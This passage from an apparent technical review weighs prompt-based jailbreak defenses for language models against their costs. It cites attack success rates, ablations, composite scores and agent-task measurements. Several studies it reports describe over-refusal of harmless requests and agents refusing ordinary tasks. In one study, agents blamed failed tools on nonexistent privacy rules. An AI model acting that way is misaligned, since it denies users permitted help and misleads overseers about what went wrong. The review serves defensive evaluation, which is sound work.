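Zhang and colleagues, who invented goal prioritization, tested ChatGPT with shorter versions of their prompt. The full prompt lowered the attack success rate from 66.4 to 3.6 percent. The rate was 10.8 percent without the two examples and 10.5 percent without the written check. Removing either part preserved most of the protection but made the defense much weaker against some attacks. When attackers asked the model to play a single character, the success rate was 2.5 percent with the full prompt, 17.5 percent without the examples and 25.0 percent without the check.

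They report only attack results for these versions, so the experiment can't show which part of the prompt lowered scores on harmless tasks. They did measure how the check affected harmless tasks in models they had trained to follow goal prioritization. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval and VicunaEval, then the attack success rate.

| | AlpacaEval | VicunaEval | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
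| Llama2-7B, with check | 77.0 | 78.8 | 4.6 |
| Llama2-7B, without check | 78.0 | 81.3 | 15.1 |
| Llama2-13B, with check | 79.0 | 85.0 | 6.6 |
| Llama2-13B, without check | 82.0 | 86.3 | 14.4 |

All four win rates were higher without the check, but the total gain was only 7 wins in 360 comparisons, which could easily be chance. The check therefore gave these trained models a good deal of protection with little or no measurable drop in win rate. This may not be true of an untrained model, which has to learn the two-part form from the prompt. The requests were also open-ended, and there was no scoring program that could misread the reply.

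Zhang and colleagues suggest another possible cause, the amount of text a model can handle at once. They compared two versions of Vicuna-7B, with limits of about 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. With goal prioritization, the AlpacaEval win rate fell by 23 points on the short-context version and 11 on the long-context one. On VicunaEval it fell by 22.5 and 20 points. The defense adds only about 800 tokens and the answers averaged about 200 words, so the prompt should have fit within either limit. If context length matters here, the more likely reason is that the long-context version was better trained on long inputs. Replacing the defense with neutral text of the same length would show whether length alone lowers the score.

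### Longer or shorter reasoning

A model that reasons in writing can use its earlier steps to produce later ones, so a defense that tells it to think carefully may improve its answers. Mai and colleagues give this explanation for GPT-4 Turbo's gains in USEBench, where its reasoning was 34 percent longer with prompt-changing defenses. The same explanation could apply to the unexplained rise in GPT-4's MT-Bench score under ICD, though a judge's preference for longer answers might also account for it.

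A defense that shortens a model's reasoning could lower its score, which might explain Llama-3.1-8B's 33-point loss on GSM8K with the self-reminder. But the answer lengths in the 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues give this explanation little support. With the self-reminder, Llama's answers to everyday requests were 10 percent shorter. Mistral's were 25 percent shorter, but it lost only one point on GSM8K, while Qwen2's were 7 percent longer and it lost 5 points. The benchmark didn't measure answer length on the math problems, where the effect may have been different.

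An evaluator should therefore record how long the reasoning is on the same questions that produced the loss or gain. If the length changed, the evaluator can give the undefended model an ordinary instruction to work step by step, and adjust that instruction until the model's reasoning is about as long as the defended model's. If the scores then match, length probably explains the difference. For models that reason in a hidden scratchpad, the evaluator can give both runs the same token limit. The limit has to leave room for the defense's safety check, or the model may run out of tokens before it answers.

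### System message or user's turn

Developers train many models to treat the system message as standing instructions and the user's turn as the task, so the same defensive sentence may have a different effect in each place. If it is in the user's turn, the model may take it for part of the question, which makes confusion about examples more likely. Text placed after the question is the last thing the model processes before it replies, so it may affect the form of the answer more strongly.

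Some models, such as Gemma-2-9B, have no system role, so Zhang and colleagues left the self-reminder out of Gemma-2-9B's tests in the 2026 benchmark. Software may also merge the system message into the user's turn without any warning. The quickest way to check for this is to print the exact text that reaches the model.

Placement alone can't explain why studies disagree about the self-reminder's effect on Llama models. Xu and colleagues and the 2026 benchmark both put it in the system message, but only the benchmark found a large loss. A clean test of placement keeps the model, wording and questions the same and compares scores with the reminder in the system message, before the question, and after the question. If the model has no system role, only the two positions in the user's turn can be compared.

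### Why some models lose more than others

If a model is already cautious, many harmless requests are close to its threshold for refusal, so a small push makes it refuse them. This fits Llama 2 and CodeLlama in the study by Zheng and colleagues. A model that struggles to follow several instructions at once may lose points because it has to rank its goals, write a safety check, imitate an example and solve the user's problem in one reply. The paper that introduced goal prioritization gives this explanation for the larger losses on small models, and *Capacity, Not Format* found that models with spare capacity could handle format requirements while others lost heavily. But neither explanation fits all the evidence. Vicuna-7B was already prone to refuse XSTest's safe questions, but goal prioritization made it refuse fewer of them. In the 2026 benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B was the best of three models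 at following checkable instructions, yet its GSM8K accuracy collapsed. Mistral was the worst at following them and lost the least on GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B may have followed the defense's format instructions so closely that the scoring program misread its answers. If so, being better at following instructions could increase a model's measured loss.

### A sequence of ablations

An ablation removes or changes one part of a system to see what that part does. The checks below start with those that take the least work. Every run should use the same questions, model version and settings.

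1. Mark the saved replies again with a tolerant program. If the loss disappears, the cause is the form of the answers.
2. Replace the defense with a neutral text of the same length and layout. If most of the loss remains, the safety instructions aren't its main cause.
3. Remove the demand for a written check or special labels, including from the examples. The appendix to the goal prioritization paper has a version of the prompt without the check.
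4. Remove the examples. If this helps, restore them in separate turns, then try a mixture of answered and refused requests.
5. Move the unchanged defense between the system message and the user's turn.
6. Match the length of the reasoning in the defended and undefended runs.
7. If refusals account for the loss, run matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests and compare the changes in log-odds.

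The developer should also rerun the attacks on any version of the defense they might use, since the part that lowers the score may also be the part that stops the attacks.

Removing one part at a time can miss causes that work together. Goal prioritization's examples demonstrate the written check, so removing the examples may also change how well the model produces the check. Testing all four combinations avoids this problem. In an invented case, a model solves 80 percent of problems without a defense and these percentages with it:

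| | With written check | Without written check |
|---|---|---|
| With examples | 40 | 72 |
| Without examples | 45 | 78 |

Removing the check adds 32 points when the examples are present and 33 when they are absent. The check therefore causes most of the loss by itself, and the examples cause about 5 or 6 points. If the model had scored 76 with the check but without the examples, removing either part would have recovered most of the loss. The combination would then be the cause, and the developer could keep whichever part gave more protection.

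## Turning measured losses into a deployment decision

A developer may have measured how much a defense lowers accuracy on ordinary questions, increases false refusals and reduces successful attacks, each on different requests. Whether the defense is worth installing depends on how often each kind of request occurs in the product and how much harm each kind of failure does.

### Weighting losses by traffic

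If w is the share of harmless traffic that a kind of request makes up, and ℓ is the defense's loss on that kind, the expected loss is

L = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₖℓₖ

The self-reminder raised Llama 3's refusals of sensitive-looking requests by 57 points. If nothing else changes and such requests are 1 percent of traffic, the overall loss is 0.57 points, which many developers would call negligible. At 20 percent of traffic, the loss is 11.4 points.

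Even the smaller figure can hide a large loss for some users. Suppose 2 percent of users, perhaps nurses, make sensitive-looking requests half the time and nobody else makes any, so that these requests are 1 percent of traffic. The refusal rate then rises by 28.5 points for those users and doesn't change for anyone else. A developer should therefore calculate the loss for each group of users and set a limit for each group as well as for the average.

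Something similar happened with Claude Fable 5, though the cause was a filter rather than a defensive prompt. The filter passes requests in high-risk fields such as biology to a weaker model. According to Data Science Dojo's *claude fable 5*, Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. That figure can be consistent with the account of a disease modeler quoted in *It blocked us at 'hello'*, an article on users' complaints. For him it happened in essentially every session, including one where he typed only "hello!"

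Llama 3 also lost 2 points of accuracy on ordinary questions. Adding that loss gives these totals:

| Sensitive-looking share | From ordinary requests | From sensitive-looking requests | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98 | 0.57 | 2.55 |
| 20% | 1.60 | 11.40 | 13.00 |

The two parts of the total are equal when about 3.4 percent of requests look sensitive. Below that share, most of the total comes from the 2-point accuracy loss, which had a margin of error of 5.5 points. A product with few sensitive-looking requests therefore needs a larger test of ordinary requests.

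The sum also counts a refusal and a wrong answer as equally bad. A user who gets a refusal can look elsewhere, but one who is told the wrong dose may act on it. The developer can multiply each loss by a severity factor, as long as they choose the factors before seeing which defense scores best.

### Agents that take many steps

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish one task. If each of n steps has a probability p of a false refusal, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one refusal is

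1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 50, this is about 39 percent. That figure is calculated rather than measured, and it depends heavily on the assumption that refusals are independent. The defense would interrupt only 1 percent of tasks if all the refusals fell in the same 1 percent, and 50 percent if no task had more than one refusal.

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) provides a rare check on this formula, using defenses that filter an agent's memory. One defense screened each of the ten memories retrieved for a question and dropped 2.2 percent of them, although none came from an attacker. If the drops were independent, about 20 percent of questions would have lost at least one memory, but only 14.9 percent did. Accuracy changed by +0.6 points (interval −2.6 to +3.8), so losing a memory often didn't make the answer wrong. An agent may likewise recover from a refused step by trying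 another approach.

In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) come closest to measuring how a defensive prompt affects harmless agent tasks. They put up to 20 harmful requests, each with a refusal, before ordinary tasks such as checking an account balance. This is ICD with more examples than usual. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that each model refused.

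| | No examples | 1 example | 3 examples | 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6 | 1.1 | 8.2 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 4 (4B) | 15.7 | 18.1 | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Gemma 4 (26B) | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

One example refusal, as in the original ICD, added at most 2.4 points, but three added up to 7.6. The results also cast doubt on whether refusals at different steps are independent, because refusals already in the conversation made later ones more likely. An agent that wrongly refuses one step may be more likely to refuse the next, although the examples here were refusals of harmful requests.

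With 20 examples, the models' average success fell by 4.3 points on BFCL Multi-Turn, a set of 200 multi-step tool tasks, and by 2.4 points on API-Bank, a set of 207 simpler ones. Llama-3.1-8B lost 20 points on API-Bank, so the other six models must have gained slightly on average.

Safety wording can also make an agent misreport its own failures. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Aarushi Singh (2026) gave four models harmless office requests and tools that returned no usable data. With a neutral system prompt, 1 of 396 replies attributed the failure to a nonexistent privacy or security rule. With two added sentences about protecting privacy and data, 15 of 380 did. The average is about 4 percent, but 9 of the 15 cases involved the medical records tool. At most 64 runs used that tool, so its rate was at least 14 percent. The tools had already failed, so the added sentences didn't prevent users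 from getting an answer, but they did make a broken system look like a policy restriction.

Developers should test whole tasks, because the interruption rate per step has to be extremely low. If interruptions are independent, keeping them to fewer than 5 percent of 50-step tasks requires a rate of about 0.1 percent per step, and confirming that rate would take thousands of steps. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents, defines over-refusal for the whole task, counting both outright refusals and unnecessary restrictions that seriously impair a permitted task.

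### What a composite score assumes

Researchers often combine safety and performance into one number. USEIndex, from Mai and colleagues, is the geometric mean of three scores:

USEIndex = (utility × safety × usability)^(1/3)

Utility is accuracy on ordinary questions, safety is 1 minus the attack success rate, and usability is 1 minus the refusal rate on sensitive-looking requests. Each is an average over seven models. The index was 0.63 with no defense, 0.61 with the self-reminder and 0.59 with ICD, so using no defense is the best of the three options on this measure.

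With equal weights, a 10 percent fall in any score cancels out an 11 percent rise in any other, no matter how common attacks or sensitive-looking requests are. Other weights change the ranking. Mai and colleagues show attack rates only in a chart, so the safety column below is inferred from the index and the other two scores.

| | Utility | Safety | Usability | Equal weights | Safety counted twice | Usability counted twice |
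|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Self-reminder | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| ICD | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The self-reminder scores higher than using no defense once safety has about 40 percent of the weight instead of a third. ICD's position is less certain because its average reduction in attacks is 8 percent in the paper's text, while the index implies about 14 points.

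The averaged indexes, 0.63 and 0.61, also hide how much the choice differs between models. Undefended Llama 3 already stopped more than 95 percent of the benchmark's attacks, so its index is at least 0.80. With the self-reminder, its index can't exceed 0.54, even if the defense stops every attack. The defended model could score higher only if safety received more than 92 percent of the weight in the index.

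Mia and colleagues weight security, utility and efficiency equally, after rescaling every measurement so that the best setup gets the top score and the worst gets zero. "No defense" ranks in the top three for both of their models. But this rescaling makes each defense's score depend on which others are in the comparison. On Qwen3.5-4B, SafeProbing, which checks for harm while the model writes, took 141 seconds per request, compared with 72 for no defense. It loses only 9 points out of 100 for speed because SmoothLLM took 825 seconds, which widened the range. Without SmoothLLM, SafeProbing would lose 42 points for the same delay and drop from half a point ahead of no defense overall to about 4 points behind.

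### The benefit on the model in use

A defense can't stop attacks that already fail. Suppose one request in a thousand is an attack, and the only cost is the 57-point rise in false refusals. Dividing the extra refusals by the attacks stopped gives the number of harmless requests refused for each attack prevented:

| Sensitive-looking share of harmless traffic | Attack success falls by 60 points | Attack success falls by 4 points |
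|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 142 |
| 20% | 190 | 2,847 |

Refusing nine harmless questions about mosquitoes may be worth accepting to prevent one dangerous answer. Whether 2,847 refusals would be worth accepting depends on how much harm the answer could do. Preventing a working weapon design could justify far more refusals than preventing an insult, so the developer should look at which attacks the defense stops as well as how many.

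The baseline attack success rate depends on the attacks tested. Fewer than 5 percent of attacks on Llama 3 succeeded in USEBench, but an average of 41.6 percent succeeded across the 13 kinds of attack that Xu and colleagues used. Mia and colleagues found the same contrast on Llama-3.1-8B, where the self-reminder lowered the success rate from 34.0 to 6.4 percent against nine jailbreaks but only from 2.5 to 2.0 percent on harmful questions asked directly.

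A more vulnerable model doesn't necessarily benefit more from a defense. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the self-reminder lowered Llama 3's average by about 37 points and Mistral's by about 22, although Mistral started at 61.9 percent and had more room to improve. They attribute the smaller drop to Mistral's weaker safety training. The self-reminder's inventors gave a similar explanation for Vicuna.

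A defense's benefit can also change during a conversation. Sun and colleagues added two sentences to the system prompt telling the model to prioritize safety and refuse harmful requests. When a harmful request came first, Llama-3.1-8B handled it safely 14.8 percent of the time with the added sentences and 5.7 percent without them. When the request followed a single ordinary task, the rates were 80.4 percent with the sentences and 38.8 percent without. Sun and colleagues didn't test the sentences on harmless tasks, so we don't know what loss to weigh against these gains.

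For agents, the developer has to count harmful actions as well as harmful replies. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that models often refused a request in chat but carried it out when given tools. In the worst case, this happened with 66 percent of the requests refused in chat.

Recent models still benefit from some safety text. Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in its chat service's system prompt improved how Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, handled harmful requests. But a reminder to consider whether files are malicious gave no additional benefit on two other 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 8*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview, the company now uses that reminder only where it is effective. Developers should likewise repeat their attack tests whenever they change models, since text that helped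 the old model may only worsen the new one's performance on harmless tasks.

### Tokens and waiting time

The longer a model's normal output, the less a defensive prompt adds in proportion. Mia and colleagues recorded these average totals per request, including any reasoning the model wrote:

| | Llama-3.1-8B, tokens | Llama-3.1-8B, seconds | Qwen3.5-4B, tokens | Qwen3.5-4B, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
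| No defense | 298 | 13.6 | 2,286 | 72.4 |
| Self-reminder | 321 | 14.7 | 2,281 | 67.4 |
| ICD | 506 | 13.3 | 2,756 | 79.3 |
| Goal prioritization | 1,035 | 14.3 | 2,952 | 70.6 |

Goal prioritization more than tripled the token count on Llama but raised it by only 29 percent on Qwen, which wrote about 1,000 tokens of reasoning even without a defense. The defense barely changed response time on either model. The self-reminder's token count on Qwen may be a copying error, because it matches another defense's to two decimal places. Xu and colleagues measured a larger delay of 1.36 seconds for the self-reminder, with 87 extra tokens.

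An agent may process the defensive text again at every step. At 800 tokens a step, goal prioritization would add 40,000 input tokens to a 50-step task, though some of that processing may be reusable. Overheads can also add up across defenses. Bhowmik's two model-based memory filters increased the agent's token use by 1.5 and 3.0 percent when used alone, and by 4.5 percent when used together.

### Adding the text only to flagged requests

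A developer could first run a detector that needs little compute, then add the defensive text only to the requests it flags. No published test seems to compare this with adding the same text to every request, but the traffic formula can give an estimate if each loss is multiplied by the share of that kind of request that the detector flags.

Suppose the detector flags 1 percent of ordinary requests, 60 percent of harmless sensitive-looking ones and 90 percent of attacks. If sensitive-looking requests make up 20 percent of traffic, Llama 3's total loss falls from 13.0 points to about 6.9, and the defense keeps roughly 90 percent of its benefit. Nearly all of the remaining loss falls on people with sensitive-looking requests, because the detector flags those far more often than ordinary ones. The true loss could be higher, because the flagged requests are probably also the ones closest to the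 model's threshold for refusal.

False alarms do less damage when the detector adds a reminder to the prompt than when it blocks the request. Bhowmik cites a test on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, in which a detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's success on harmless tasks from 69.0 to 41.5 percent. If the detector had only added a reminder, the model could have completed some of the blocked tasks. A developer can measure the reminder's effect by running the same harmless tasks and attacks three ways: with no defense, with the reminder on every request, and with the reminder only on flagged requests.
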